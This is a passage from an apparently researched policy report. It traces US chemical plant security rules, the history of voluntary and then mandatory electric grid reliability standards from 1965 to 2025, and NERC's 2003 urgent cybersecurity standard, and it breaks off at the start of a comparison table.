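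Nobody has measured how many plants have cut back on security. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it had no power to collect the information from companies. GAO did not report whether any of the six companies it interviewed had dropped protections, and six companies that volunteered would not reliably represent the rest. The old inspection records could have served as a baseline, but they are no longer usable.

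No attack has tested the plants since the rules lapsed either, but that is only weak evidence for Paul's view. Suppose the rules had kept the chance of a serious attack somewhere in the country at 2 per cent a year and the lapse doubled it to 4 per cent. The chance of three years without an attack would be 94 per cent with the rules and 88 per cent without them, so three such years would do little to show whether the lapse had raised the risk.

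In February 2025, CISA finished a draft assessment of risks to the chemical sector, with a plan for reducing them. Both have been on hold while the administration reviews its critical infrastructure policy, and in May 2026 officials had no publication date for either. The last assessment CISA completed dates from 2015.

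## Why voluntary grid reliability rules lasted from 1968 to 2003

Chemical plants lost their binding federal rules after 16 years, but electric utilities' voluntary rules lasted 35 years despite several large blackouts. For the last few of those years, the industry's own rule-writing body was asking Congress to replace the rules.

### How one line can black out four states

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each of the four networks that cover most of North America as "essentially one large machine". Many companies own parts of each network, but electricity flows the same way regardless of who owns them. It spreads over every available path between generators and customers, and if one line goes out of service, its power shifts immediately to the others. Generation must also match demand from moment to moment because the grid itself stores no electricity.

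Imagine three lines that run side by side to a city. Each has a different owner and can safely carry 100 megawatts.

- If each line carries 80 megawatts and one fails, the other two have to carry 240 between them, or 120 each. Safety switches disconnect overloaded lines before the heat damages them, so both drop out and the city goes dark.
- If each line carries 60 megawatts and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the lights stay on.

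Engineers call a failure that spreads from line to line a cascade. The main defence is to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one part. In this example, no line could carry more than 66 megawatts, so a third of the capacity would go unused. A company that ignores the limit gets more use out of its line, and on most days nothing goes wrong, but when something does, its neighbours' customers lose power too.

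A cascading power failure began in Pennsylvania on the morning of 5 June 1967. A Philadelphia Electric line was carrying 600 megawatts, more than it had ever carried. The load heated the line until it sagged too close to a local line beneath it and short-circuited. Control equipment then shut down a new power station that fed the line, as designed, and the region was suddenly short of power. Other lines and plants disconnected in turn. About 13 million people in four states lost power, some of them for nearly ten hours, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967).

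Cutting off some customers within seconds might have kept the power on for the rest. Only one of the 12 companies in the regional pool had equipment that did this automatically. A utility that installs it agrees to black out some of its own customers to protect other utilities' customers, which is hard to justify if neighbouring utilities have not done the same.

Utilities could avoid their neighbours' faults by disconnecting from them, but they would also lose their neighbours' help. Lee White, who chaired the Federal Power Commission (FPC), FERC's predecessor, told the senators about a generating failure in California that was about as large as the one in Pennsylvania. It had not cut off a single customer, because connected systems made up the loss. He thought utilities needed stronger connections to each other and closer coordination in planning and running them.

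### The 1965 blackout and the bill that failed

The north-eastern blackout of November 1965 had already made this a national issue. It began when a safety device near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line, and left New York City dark for at least eight hours. White said a dozen or more area-wide failures had followed in other parts of the country by June 1967.

Three days after the mid-Atlantic failure, the FPC sent Congress the Electric Power Reliability Act, introduced as S. 1934. It would have given the commission several new powers over all of the country's roughly 3,600 utilities, including those that cities, cooperatives and the federal government owned:

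- It could issue reliability standards with legal force, after consulting regional councils of utilities.
- It could order a utility to take part in its regional council.
- It could block new high-voltage lines that did not fit the Act's aims.
- It could order utilities to connect their systems.

Many of the objections had little to do with reliability standards. Lee Chambard, New Mexico's chief utility regulator, told a field hearing in April 1968 that the bill was "superfluous in many respects". He feared above all that its power over new lines would restrict or even end the states' say in where the lines went. J. Burns Beal, a regulator from Idaho, argued that the industry was already doing what the bill proposed. Forty western systems had recently set up a council that used computers to study their network's stability. "Most problems have been solved on a voluntary basis," he said in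 the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Electric Power Reliability* (1968), though he also mentioned that an iced-up wire had cut off power in two or three western states that January.

The industry's best argument was its record of reliable service. Robert Gerdes, president of the Edison Electric Institute, the association of investor-owned utilities, told a House committee in March 1969 that customers had power 99.98 per cent of the time, or all but about 105 minutes a year on average. The figure was impressive, but it mostly reflected outages from fallen branches and blown fuses, and the bill was aimed at rare failures that cut off millions of people at once. Even if a whole region went dark for eight hours once in ten years, its average for the decade would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

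In *Legislating for Electric Power Reliability*, FPC commissioner Carver (1969) thought the legislation had strayed from its purpose. He doubted that anyone would have pushed hard for a law if the second blackout had not come so soon after the first. The Congress sitting in November 1965 had one bill before it, the next had nine, and the one after that had eight. Debate over the bills also spread to other issues. A dispute over a power line near the Civil War battlefield at Antietam came up on the first day of hearings, and by 1969 the leading bill would have created a Council on the Environment with a say over new lines. State regulators had their own version, in which boards of state officials would choose the routes. Carver supported protecting the landscape, but he pointed out that extra reviews would delay new lines and could make the power supply less reliable.

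He also doubted that the proposed councils would work. They would have brought together almost 500 investor-owned generating systems, more than 2,000 public ones, about 1,000 cooperatives and some 40 federal systems. Many of these had long distrusted each other. The bills did not explain how the councils would vote or deal with a member that refused to cooperate.

Carver favored federal laws that would speed up the building of important lines, clarify how far utilities could coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and create a forum for setting technical standards. Such a forum was close to the original purpose of the 1967 bill. Engineers from all parts of the industry could already agree on what had caused a blackout, so Congress might have found it easier to pass a law on technical standards alone. By June 1969, though, neither the administration nor the FPC had a bill before Congress.

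### How the voluntary system worked

By then the industry had its own organisation, NERC, which utilities founded in June 1968, when the N still stood for "National". First and Faugust trace its design to recommendations from the FPC and to an informal committee that had written voluntary operating guides since 1962. NERC was founded less than two months after the field hearings in the West, and the timing suited opponents of the bill, who could now point to a national body as well as regional ones. But the FPC had itself recommended such a body, so NERC was not simply a way to keep the government out.

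The regional groups sent NERC their criteria for planning and running their systems, and NERC used these to develop voluntary criteria for the whole network. By the 1980s it had divided reliability into adequacy and security. Adequacy meant having enough power for customers at all times, allowing for expected outages, and security meant being able to withstand a sudden disturbance such as the loss of a line.

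Only peer pressure and its own interest in a stable grid pushed a utility to follow the criteria. If a utility loaded its lines too heavily, engineers from neighbouring companies could complain at the next council meeting, but NERC could not fine it. A utility expelled from the council would still have been connected to the grid.

No federal law supported NERC's work either. Abel, Parker and Stitt (2005), in *Electric Utility Restructuring*, a report for Congress, explain that states enforced reliability through their utility commissions, at the level of service to retail customers. State enforcement poorly suited a network that crossed state lines. Carver had warned that a state might judge a new line or plant only by what it did for the state's own citizens, even if customers elsewhere depended on it.

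Standards of cooperation varied by region. *The DOE National Power Grid* (1980) counted between 26 and 30 power pools, some with formal agreements and professional staff and others with neither. Each utility decided whether to join a pool and how much to take part. Nearly all utilities belonged to a regional reliability council, but some councils were more active and better staffed than others. In 1980, a NERC committee was still discussing whether to turn the national criteria into rules or let each region agree on its own rules.

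The arrangement nevertheless suited the industry at the time. About 200 large utilities each generated, transmitted and delivered power in a territory that the state had reserved for them. If a utility left a third of a line's capacity idle for safety, or paid crews to cut back trees, state regulators would normally let it recover the cost from its customers, who couldn't buy power elsewhere, so it had little to gain by skimping. It also had little reason to hide information from neighbouring utilities, which didn't compete for its customers and might have to help it in an emergency. But the system still relied on every company caring about its neighbours' opinion and employing competent engineers.

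### New York in 1977

Lightning struck Consolidated Edison's lines on the evening of 13 July 1977. Within about an hour the company had lost its entire load, and New York City and neighbouring Westchester County had lost power. Past Daily's *New York Blackout*, which reproduces news reports from that week, gives the area's population as 10 million. The FPC called such failures "intolerable" and said the company had not done enough to protect its customers since 1965.

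In its interim findings, the commission accused Con Edison of an "inability to provide reliable service", according to Time's *Will the utility see the light?*. The company had not cut off enough customers in time to keep the power on for the rest, and it had not started all of its standby generators. In June 1978, the final staff report, *Con Edison power failure of July 13 and 14, 1977*, blamed a combination of natural events, faulty equipment, questionable design and operator mistakes.

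This blackout was a worse embarrassment for the voluntary system than the one in 1965, because NERC had existed for nine years. But it was a weaker argument for national rules, because it was largely confined to Con Edison's territory and investigators found most of its causes there. Regulators could respond by making Con Edison improve its equipment and training, without examining utilities elsewhere in the country.

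Washington was also reorganising its energy agencies. FERC replaced the FPC in October 1977, but the law that created the Department of Energy led to another office in the department taking over reliability. FERC's staff finished the New York investigation only because they had already started it. The agency with the most experience of regulating utilities therefore lost responsibility for reliability just as it returned to the news.

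Congress did respond in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. It ordered the Energy Department to study reliability and allowed it to recommend standards to the industry, but not to enforce them. Another part of the act had a larger effect in the long run because it began to open electricity generation to companies other than the established utilities.

### Competition and the western blackouts of 1996

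A second law, passed in 1992, went much further by promoting competition in the wholesale market, where generators sell power to the companies that deliver it. Utilities had built the connections between their territories mainly to help each other, but traders now wanted to use them to move cheap power over long distances.

In the three-line example, the safety limit leaves about 100 megawatts of capacity unused. If power is $10 per megawatt-hour cheaper at one end than at the other, using that capacity would be worth about $1,000 an hour to whoever sold the extra power. Under the old system, a utility that respected the limit could pass the cost on to its customers, but in a competitive market it might lose the sale to a rival.

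Competition also made the rules harder to agree on. Limits on how much power a line could carry now determined which companies' sales could go ahead, and a new generating company had reason to distrust limits set by established utilities. Companies became warier of telling each other when their plants would be out of service, since a competitor could use the information to raise its price. The market also brought in traders and independent generators, who had never been part of the old circle of utility engineers.

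Two blackouts in the summer of 1996 made these worries harder to dismiss. On 2 July a failure that started in the northern Rockies cut off about 2 million customers. On 10 August heavily loaded lines in the Pacific Northwest sagged into trees, and about 7.5 million customers across the western states, Canada and Mexico lost power. Idaho's regulator had told the Senate in 1968 that cooperation in this same region was the best way to avoid blackouts.

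But competition was not obviously to blame, since an overheated line had also sagged in 1967, when the utilities involved were all monopolies. The dispute has never been fully settled. Abel and her co-authors reported that most experts thought restructuring had so far made the grid less reliable, because its builders had not designed it for so much trade. However, the Department of Energy's *The Relationship between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability* (2006) notes that the official investigation of the 2003 blackout did not find restructuring among its causes. The case for binding rules did not depend on the answer, because competition weakened companies' reasons for obeying unenforced rules even if it never caused a blackout.

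Western utilities responded by putting penalties into private contracts. Starting in 1999, a company could sign an agreement with the regional council and accept fines if it broke certain reliability rules. This was stronger than peer pressure because a court could enforce the agreement. Without a law, though, the contracts bound only the companies that signed them, and a company that declined remained connected to the same grid.

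### Two panels and a draft law

In January 1997, five months after the second western blackout, an Energy Department task force began to study how to keep the grid reliable in a competitive market. In an interim report that July, the task force recommended that Congress clarify FERC's authority over a self-regulating reliability body and extend FERC's jurisdiction over the high-voltage grid. Without a new law, FERC would have struggled to support binding rules, because most of its regulation did not cover municipal utilities, cooperatives and federal power agencies.

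NERC appointed a panel of its own in August 1997. By December the panel had concluded that NERC should become an organisation with the power to set reliability standards, measure compliance and punish violations. It would need a board independent of the utilities, as well as government oversight. The panel wanted a body with "unquestioned impartiality", which a group of utilities could no longer offer once its members were competing with newcomers.

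The task force reached much the same conclusion in its final report of September 1998. Representatives of all the main parts of the industry helped develop its 28 recommendations, 15 of which dealt with turning NERC into a self-regulatory body with real authority. The model was the American stock exchanges, which write and enforce rules for their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. NERC would do the same for utilities, and FERC would check that the process was fair and served the public.

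Under the new plan, industry experts would write the standards and the government would give them legal force, whereas S. 1934, the 1967 plan, would have had the government issue them. This arrangement was easier for utilities to accept, and it answered the old complaint that officials in Washington did not know how to run a grid.

NERC rebuilt itself on these lines within about a year. It now had an independent board, a new process for writing standards and a programme for checking compliance with them, and lacked only the legal power to enforce them.

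Agreeing on a draft law took longer. The main disputes were over how much authority the regional councils should have and how to divide responsibility between the states and the federal government. Several drafts were circulating in 1998, and NERC, its members and the Energy Department combined what they considered the best parts of each. NERC's board approved the result on 1 February 1999.

The supporters were fighting over many other issues in the electricity market, but they agreed on how to enforce its reliability rules. They included the associations of investor-owned utilities, public utilities and rural cooperatives, which Carver had described as old antagonists. They also included the independent generators' association, a group of large industrial customers, the Canadian industry's association, and Enron, then an energy trader.

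### Why the bills failed

The text reached Congress quickly. In 1999 Senator Frank Murkowski introduced the Clinton administration's electricity bill, S. 1047, which largely adopted it. Senator Craig Thomas used it in S. 516, as did Representatives Steve Largent and Ed Markey in H.R. 2050. First and Faugust describe these as restructuring bills, and none became law.

They contained much else that was in dispute. *Report Electric Utility* (1998), published by the Energy Bar Association, listed the contentious issues in the debate over deregulation. Besides reliability, they included:

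- the division of authority between states and the federal government
- who should pay for old power plants that could not survive in a competitive market
- whether large companies could manipulate prices
- how to treat public utilities and the government's own power agencies
- support for renewable energy

A member of Congress could favour enforceable reliability standards and still vote against a bill because of any one of these.

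States disagreed about whether to introduce competition. By early 2005, 24 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws or issued orders letting customers choose their supplier, though five of the 24 had since delayed their plans. The other states, many of them in the South-east, were not actively pursuing competition. A national restructuring bill therefore divided Congress by region as well as by party. California's power crisis of 2000–2001 and the collapse of Enron made restructuring look much riskier, which made any bill that promoted it harder to pass.

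Congress had a chance to separate reliability from restructuring. In June 2000 the Senate passed S. 2071, a bill devoted to reliability, without a recorded vote. The House never passed it. One likely reason is that supporters of wider restructuring did not want to give up its most popular part, since members who had already voted to prevent blackouts would have less reason to accept the rest. In 2002 the Senate put reliability rules into a broad energy bill, but negotiators from the two chambers could not agree on a final version before the session ended.

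### Which explanation fits

One explanation for 35 years of voluntary rules is that they worked, which is at least partly right for most of the period. Abel and her co-authors say many other countries envied the American power supply, and nearly two decades passed between the New York failure and the blackouts of 1996. Fear had also led the utilities to spend heavily. Carver wrote that the areas hit in 1965 and 1967 had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to improvements, and that utilities elsewhere had committed similar sums.

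But a good record doesn't prove that companies were following the rules, because a utility could overload a line on a mild day without causing a blackout. By the end of 1997, NERC's own panel no longer thought voluntary compliance was enough. The rules' success can help explain why Congress did nothing in the 1970s and 1980s, but not why it later failed to pass a law that the industry was requesting.

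Resistance by utilities has the same limitation. It mattered in the late 1960s, when their main association asked what problem the bills were meant to solve. By February 1999 that association supported binding standards. Some individual companies may still have preferred not to have them, but the organised industry was no longer the obstacle.

The states' concern for their own powers lasted longer. It appears in the hearings of 1968, the state regulators' bill of 1969 and the drafting disputes of 1998, but it was strongest where federal law threatened their control over power line routes or electricity sales to households. New Mexico's objections in 1968 were mainly about lines. The 1999 text contained a compromise on reliability standards that most interested groups could support, but the wider bills reopened the argument on other subjects.

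The best explanation for the failures after 1998 is that Congress kept tying reliability to bills it could not pass. A proposal for standards had suffered in the same way in the 1960s, when it became entangled with scenery, power line routes and rivalry between public and private utilities. This explanation is incomplete, because Congress could have revived the Senate's separate bill if enough members had thought the matter urgent. Reliability had wide support, but few members considered it urgent while most of the country had power, and few were willing to give up anything else to get it.

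In 2005, two years after a much larger blackout, Congress made reliability standards enforceable using NERC's 1999 text almost word for word, so the wording of the law had not been the obstacle.

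## The 2003 blackout and the law that made grid standards enforceable

The blackout that finally led Congress to act began in northern Ohio on 14 August 2003, an ordinary summer day. The temperature reached 87°F (31°C), and demand for power was high but below earlier peaks. At 15:05 the local network could still have survived the loss of any one of its main lines or generators. An hour later it failed, and much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power.

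### One afternoon in Ohio

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute. The two main organisations involved were FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the regional body that was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's network.

- 12:15: Bad data disrupted a computer model that MISO used to spot dangers on the grid. An analyst fixed the fault, forgot to switch the model's automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. After further errors, the model was not fully working again until 16:04.
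- 13:31: A large FirstEnergy generator on Lake Erie shut down, so the lines into Cleveland and Akron had to carry more power.
- 14:14: The alarm system in FirstEnergy's control room failed soon after this time. The company had no procedure to make sure its operators would know.
- 15:05: A high-voltage line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators did not realise they had lost it. Within the hour, trees took out two more of the company's main lines.
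- 15:39: Smaller lines began to fail as the power shifted onto them.
- 15:46: By about this time FirstEnergy, MISO and neighbouring utilities had begun to see the danger. The only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, more than a fifth of the area's load. Nobody tried, and it may already have been too late.
- 16:06: An overloaded line shut down and closed the main path for power from eastern Ohio into the north of the state. Lines and power stations across a wide area then disconnected automatically to protect themselves. Within five minutes the Northeast had split from the rest of the eastern network.

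About 50 million people lost power, some for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States ran from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 40 times what FirstEnergy might have had to cut on purpose to prevent it. As in 1967, the utility where the trouble started lacked adequate equipment to make such a cut automatically.

### Broken rules and missing rules

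NERC found seven violations of its voluntary standards, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company did not return its network to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, and it did not warn its neighbours. It also failed to use its own software to check the network's condition, and its monitoring equipment did not alert operators to problems. MISO committed two violations by relying on out-of-date data and not warning other regional bodies. MISO and PJM, its eastern counterpart, shared the seventh because they had no joint procedure for problems near their common border.

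None of the seven violations concerned trees, although trees had knocked out all three of FirstEnergy's main lines. The task force argued that companies needed a tree-trimming programme to meet their general duty to keep the network secure, but NERC's standards did not define what such a programme had to include. NERC and the industry had known that several standards were vague but had been slow to fix them. Even when NERC's auditors found a fault, the company did not have to correct it.

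The task force's main recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, "with substantial penalties for non-compliance". It thought that clear, binding standards "might have averted the start of this blackout", and that caution is fair. The threat of a fine could not have made operators respond to alarms that never sounded, but it could have given FirstEnergy a reason to buy backup monitoring and train its staff years earlier. Enforcement alone would have done little about trees, because there was not yet a rule to enforce.

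Ontario's experience supports a national law for a different reason. NERC's standards had been legally binding there since May 2002, according to NERC's *Milestones*, a short history of its rules. But Ontario's law did not apply to utilities in Ohio, and the province still lost power. Parts of it had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

### Two more years in Congress

Congress already had suitable wording in NERC's 1999 text. By November 2003, a broad energy bill included mandatory reliability rules for high-voltage lines, as CBS News' *Energy Bill Runs Out Of Gas* reported. The House approved the bill 246 to 180 on 18 November. Three days later, a Senate motion to end debate fell short of the 60 votes it needed, with 57 in favor and 40 against, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

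The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Won't Act Now on Energy Bill* noted that the grid rules had broad support. Senators objected to other parts of the bill, including $25.7 billion in tax breaks and a limit on the liability of companies that made MTBE, a petrol additive blamed for polluting water supplies. The senators worried about MTBE came mainly from the Northeast, much of which had just lost power. They feared their states could not recover losses from polluted water, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Republican leaders declare energy bill dead for the year*. Sources in Congress and the industry told the same journal, in *Senate GOP leaders affirm energy bill dead for the year*, that the bill had died because of expensive pet projects and House Republican leaders' refusal to give up the MTBE provision.

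Frank Maisano, a spokesman for both MTBE producers and electric utilities, predicted that a bill with "popular items like ethanol and electricity standards" could pass the next year. The popularity of these items helps explain the delay, because supporters of the wider bill had little reason to let them pass alone. The same reasoning may have held back the separate reliability bill of 2000.

The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005, without the MTBE provision and with NERC's text almost unchanged. First and Faugust credit the blackout with creating the political momentum for the Act, but that momentum wasn't enough to pass the grid rules on their own. They had to wait for agreement on the rest of national energy policy.

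### How Section 215 divides the work

Under Section 215, enacted in the *Electricity Modernization Act of 2005*, FERC certifies a single industry body to write and enforce reliability standards. That body must be independent of the companies it regulates but give them a fair say in its decisions.

Suppose FERC wants a rule on trees near power lines.

1. It can order the industry body to submit a standard on that subject.
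2. Industry experts draft the standard and the industry votes on it. Under NERC's usual procedure, it needs a two-thirds majority.
3. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It must give "due weight" to the industry body's technical expertise, though not on questions of competition. It cannot rewrite the draft to say, for instance, that branches must stay four metres from a line.
4. Once FERC approves the standard, companies must obey it. If one lets its trees grow too close, the industry body can fine it after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing. The fine takes effect no sooner than the 31st day after FERC receives notice of it, and FERC can change or cancel it. FERC can also fine companies directly.

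Fines must reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to fix it. The law also applies to city utilities, cooperatives and federal power agencies, and it covers protection against cyberattack. But neither FERC nor the industry body can order anyone to expand the grid by building a line or a power station. States may keep their own reliability rules as long as these don't conflict with the federal standards.

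Unlike the chemical security law of 2006, Section 215 has no sunset.

### From 107 drafts to 83 binding standards

Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the procedures, and FERC finished two days early, on 3 February 2006. FERC warned in Order 672, *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006), that standards should not reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning whatever the least willing companies would accept. That July, it certified NERC as the industry body.

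NERC had already turned its old policies into measurable standards, and it submitted 107 of them. FERC's Order 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), approved 83 and left 24 pending until FERC had more information. It also told NERC to significantly improve 56 of the 83. FERC explained that companies already followed most of these standards voluntarily, and that rejecting them would leave no standard in place while NERC worked on better ones. Enforcement began on 18 June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout.

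This was a sensible way to start, but it left NERC with more than 330 instructions to carry out. After three years it had dealt with only about 15 per cent of them, according to First and Faugust. NERC had expected each standard to take 12 to 15 months, but the average was nearly 22. Companies complained that the work took their experts away from running the grid and that FERC was too prescriptive about technical matters.

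In 2010 FERC objected that the companies that would have to obey a standard also voted on it, and that their votes had indefinitely delayed one that FERC had ordered. FERC made NERC change its procedures. From 2011, if the normal process failed to produce what FERC had ordered, NERC's board could hold another vote with a 60 per cent threshold or have a draft written without waiting for the industry to agree. By March 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 instructions FERC had issued, and the board did not invoke its new power until 2024.

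### The flood of minor violations

FERC had told NERC to concentrate at first on the most serious violations, but NERC and its regional bodies treated every violation with the same rigour. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008 alone. Even a minor lapse that carried no fine could require a settlement agreement, a formal plan to fix the problem and proof that the company had fixed it. FERC added to the work that year by demanding detailed records and deciding to review settlements as closely as disputed cases.

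By October 2009 the backlog was so large that NERC sent FERC 564 penalties in one batch, covering 140 companies. Of the penalties, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

NERC then moved to enforcement based on risk. From 2011, if a company had already fixed a minor violation, NERC could record it as a short entry in a spreadsheet. From 2015, the scope of an audit depended on how much harm a company could do to the grid, and the least risky violations no longer led to formal enforcement. FERC supported most of these changes but insisted that the public be able to see even minor violations. In 2022 it refused to let NERC drop the minimum frequency of audits for the organisations that operate the grid.

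The changes clearly reduced paperwork, but FERC said in 2014 that their direct benefit to reliability was hard to gauge. Some of the early effort had gone into rules of little value. In 2013 FERC let NERC retire 34 requirements because they duplicated others or did little to protect the grid, and it later approved retiring 70 more.

NERC's programme had imposed about $47.8 million in penalties by the end of 2016, according to James Stanton's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* in Power Magazine. That averages about $4,000 per company per year over nine and a half years and roughly 1,300 companies. Stanton, a compliance consultant, put the cost of managing compliance at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company and hundreds of thousands for a large one. Consultants have an interest in high estimates, but his figures suggest that most companies spent far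 more on paperwork and staff than on fines.

A few penalties were much larger, such as the $25 million Florida Power & Light agreed to pay after a blackout in 2008. DHS's penalties on chemical sites were far smaller, so utilities had much more reason than chemical sites to take the threat of a fine seriously.

### Whether the grid became more reliable

The best evidence that the binding standards work is the record of trees touching power lines. NERC now has a detailed standard on trees, and no such contact caused a cascading outage between the start of enforcement and 2025. The worst contact in that period, in 2007, cut off 270 megawatts and about 40,000 customers.

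Two other major blackouts occurred while the standards were in force, in Florida in 2008 and in Arizona and southern California in 2011. Both involved human error and operators who lacked a clear picture of the network, which had also been a problem in 2003. In Florida, an engineer had disabled protective equipment without telling the control room.

Stanton also cites a 2016 NERC assessment that power losses caused by transmission failures were "improving". That measure excludes weather, and NERC was judging a system it helped to run.

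Large blackouts are too rare for a simple comparison of the periods before and after 2007 to show whether the new rules made a difference. The major ones described here occurred about once every six years from 1965 to 2003. Suppose they continued to arrive at random at that rate and the new rules changed nothing. Eighteen years would then bring three on average, with a 42 per cent chance of two or fewer.

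Other things changed besides the standards. MISO's monitoring software was still under development on the day of the blackout but was fully working by the following April, more than three years before any fine was possible. Other companies presumably trimmed trees and trained operators because they had seen what happened to FirstEnergy. Because the standards took effect across the connected grid at once, there is no similar group of American utilities without them to compare against. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, leave open whether the old kind of cascade is rare because of the standards or because of "sheer luck".

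The case for the standards is stronger when it is based on what they changed directly. Before 2007, a utility could fail an audit and do nothing, but afterwards it had to fix the problem and could be fined. That should make some failures less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

### Preparing power stations for winter

Winter weather allows a better comparison, because for a decade advice on it was voluntary while other reliability rules were binding. Severe cold can freeze equipment at power stations just as people turn up their heating. If too many stations stop, grid operators have to cut off customers to keep the whole network from collapsing.

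This happened in the south-western United States in 2011. NERC began work on a binding standard but dropped it after a committee ranked extreme weather a low priority and concluded that guidelines were enough. First and Faugust call this decision "one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's history as the official standards body. NERC offered guidance and training seminars instead, and kept to that approach after another cold spell in 2014.

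Despite this advice, a third of the power station owners and operators who answered a survey still had no provisions for winter as of 2019. NERC had restarted work on a standard after another cold spell in 2018, but had not finished it when a much worse cold spell struck Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. Grid operators made the largest deliberate power cut in US history, and hundreds of people died.

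FERC approved the first binding winter rules that August. They required owners to prepare a cold-weather plan, protect equipment from freezing, inspect it every year and train staff. Stronger rules followed in 2023 and required owners to fix equipment that could not withstand specified temperatures.

The industry's draft of the 2023 rules had large gaps. Owners could declare themselves exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons, existing power stations had five years to install protection, and some repairs had no deadline. FERC approved the rules so that something would be in force, then ordered NERC to set objective criteria for exemptions and tighten the deadlines. In January 2025, NERC's board used its special powers again to finish improved winter rules.

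Some companies argued that they should not have to comply until they had a way to recover the cost. FERC replied that cost recovery was a separate matter they could raise elsewhere. The companies' objection suggests why ten years of advice had not been enough. As with chemical plants, the owner pays for the protection, but much of the harm from a failure falls on others, in this case the households that lose their heating.

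The delay also exposes a weakness in Section 215, which makes standards enforceable but does nothing about a danger until someone decides to write a standard for it. FERC could have ordered a winter standard from the start, and NERC could have written one, but power station owners still faced no binding winter rule for a decade after the 2011 freeze.

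## The voluntary grid cybersecurity standard of 2003–2006

The grid had a cybersecurity standard before anyone could legally enforce one. FERC first tried to make security a condition of trading in the electricity market, but its plan failed. NERC then used an emergency procedure to adopt a voluntary standard, Urgent Action 1200, which its board approved on 13 August 2003, one day before the Northeast blackout.

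Utilities had known about the weaknesses for years. In 1997 a government advisory committee found that some grid controls could be reached through utilities' office networks, and that anyone with the right phone number could trip certain circuit breakers. Some remote-access passwords had not been changed in years. Utilities did little about these weaknesses until FERC threatened government action after September 2001, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns*.

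### FERC's attempt to use the market

In July 2002 FERC proposed a standard design for the country's wholesale electricity markets. The proposal, *Remedying Undue Discrimination Through Open Access Transmission Service* (2002), fills about 140 pages of the Federal Register, with a few paragraphs and an appendix on security near the end. FERC could not yet approve binding reliability standards, but it could set the terms on which companies used transmission lines, so it proposed to include security requirements in those terms.

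From January 2004, each company in the market would have had to certify every year that it met a minimum security standard. An officer would have signed the form and listed any requirements the company had not met. A company that failed to comply would have lost direct access to the market. Even buyers and sellers outside FERC's jurisdiction would have had to show that they had a basic security programme before a regulated utility carried their power.

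This penalty was severe because a generating company without market access would struggle to sell its power. FERC would still have relied on companies to report on themselves, though a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. The industry also had a large part in shaping the standard, which a NERC advisory group had drafted.

The security rules depended on what happened to the market plan. Linda Breathitt, a FERC commissioner who supported the proposal, called it "anything but simple". She expected a dispute over FERC's claim that it could regulate the power lines utilities used to serve their own local customers. In April 2003, FERC announced a white paper on how it intended to change the plan.

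Miller recalls in *How it started, where it's going* that the market design failed and the security appendix stalled with it. He worked in security at the western utility PacifiCorp at the time and later became one of the first auditors of the mandatory standards. As with the reliability bills in Congress, a fairly popular measure was held up because it was part of a much more controversial one.

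### The urgent procedure

NERC unveiled its own proposal on 9 April 2003. Poulsen (2003) reported that week in *Sparks over US power grid cybersecurity* that the proposal was based on the same broad standards the government had been considering.

Charles Noble, an information security specialist at New England's grid operator, chaired the drafting team. NERC's normal process would have taken two years or more, and Noble thought leaving known weaknesses open that long was an unacceptable risk. A NERC committee unanimously agreed to use the urgent procedure.

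The best evidence for adopting the standard quickly was a computer worm called Slammer, which spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. It left at least two organisations unable to control their parts of the grid from their main control centres for several hours, though no customers lost power. Noble (2003) wrote in *Request to Approve Proposed Cyber Security Standard*, a letter to NERC's voters, that people who studied the incidents believed the proposed standard would have prevented at least one of them.

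Noble's letter also cited a less useful figure, an FBI count of 82,094 cyber incidents in 2002, which does not show how many could have affected the grid.

He also gave the voters a political reason to approve the standard, warning that the federal government or several states might impose their own rules if the industry did not act. Some companies agreed. The utility Ameren told NERC that summer that it was better for NERC to deal with the problem than to have more legislation or regulation.

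Members voted between 12 and 21 May. NERC weighted the votes by industry segment, and the standard won the usual two-thirds majority on the first ballot. But opponents had sent so many comments that NERC held a conference call with them on 16 June instead of contacting each one. Members then voted again on the same text and had approved it by the end of June.

According to the *Standard Authorization Request Form* (Noble, 2003), which set out the plan for a permanent replacement, the board voted on the standard on 13 August 2003. That was the day before the blackout, so the standard can't have resulted from it, although Miller remembers it that way. The blackout did add to the pressure for the replacement, since 13 of the official investigation's 46 recommendations concerned cybersecurity.

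### What companies had to do

Under Urgent Action 1200, a company had to:

- write a cybersecurity policy
- list its critical cyber assets, meaning the computers, software and networks essential to running the grid reliably
- define a boundary around those assets and control physical and electronic access across it
- train staff and check the backgrounds of people with access
- respond to security incidents and report them to the industry's information-sharing centre
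- plan how to recover if a critical system failed

These were ordinary precautions. The version in FERC's 2002 proposal, for example, required companies to replace default passwords, close unused accounts and install antivirus software. Poulsen wrote in an article republished by The Register that the rules "aren't exactly revolutionary".

The standard applied to the owners and operators of transmission lines and power stations. It also applied to the organisations that run the grid from control rooms: control areas, which balance supply and demand within their territories, and reliability coordinators, which watch over wider regions, as MISO was supposed to do in 2003. In practice the standard focused on control centres, and it was narrower than FERC's proposal in several ways.

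| | FERC's proposal (2002) | Urgent Action 1200 (2003) |
|---|---|---|
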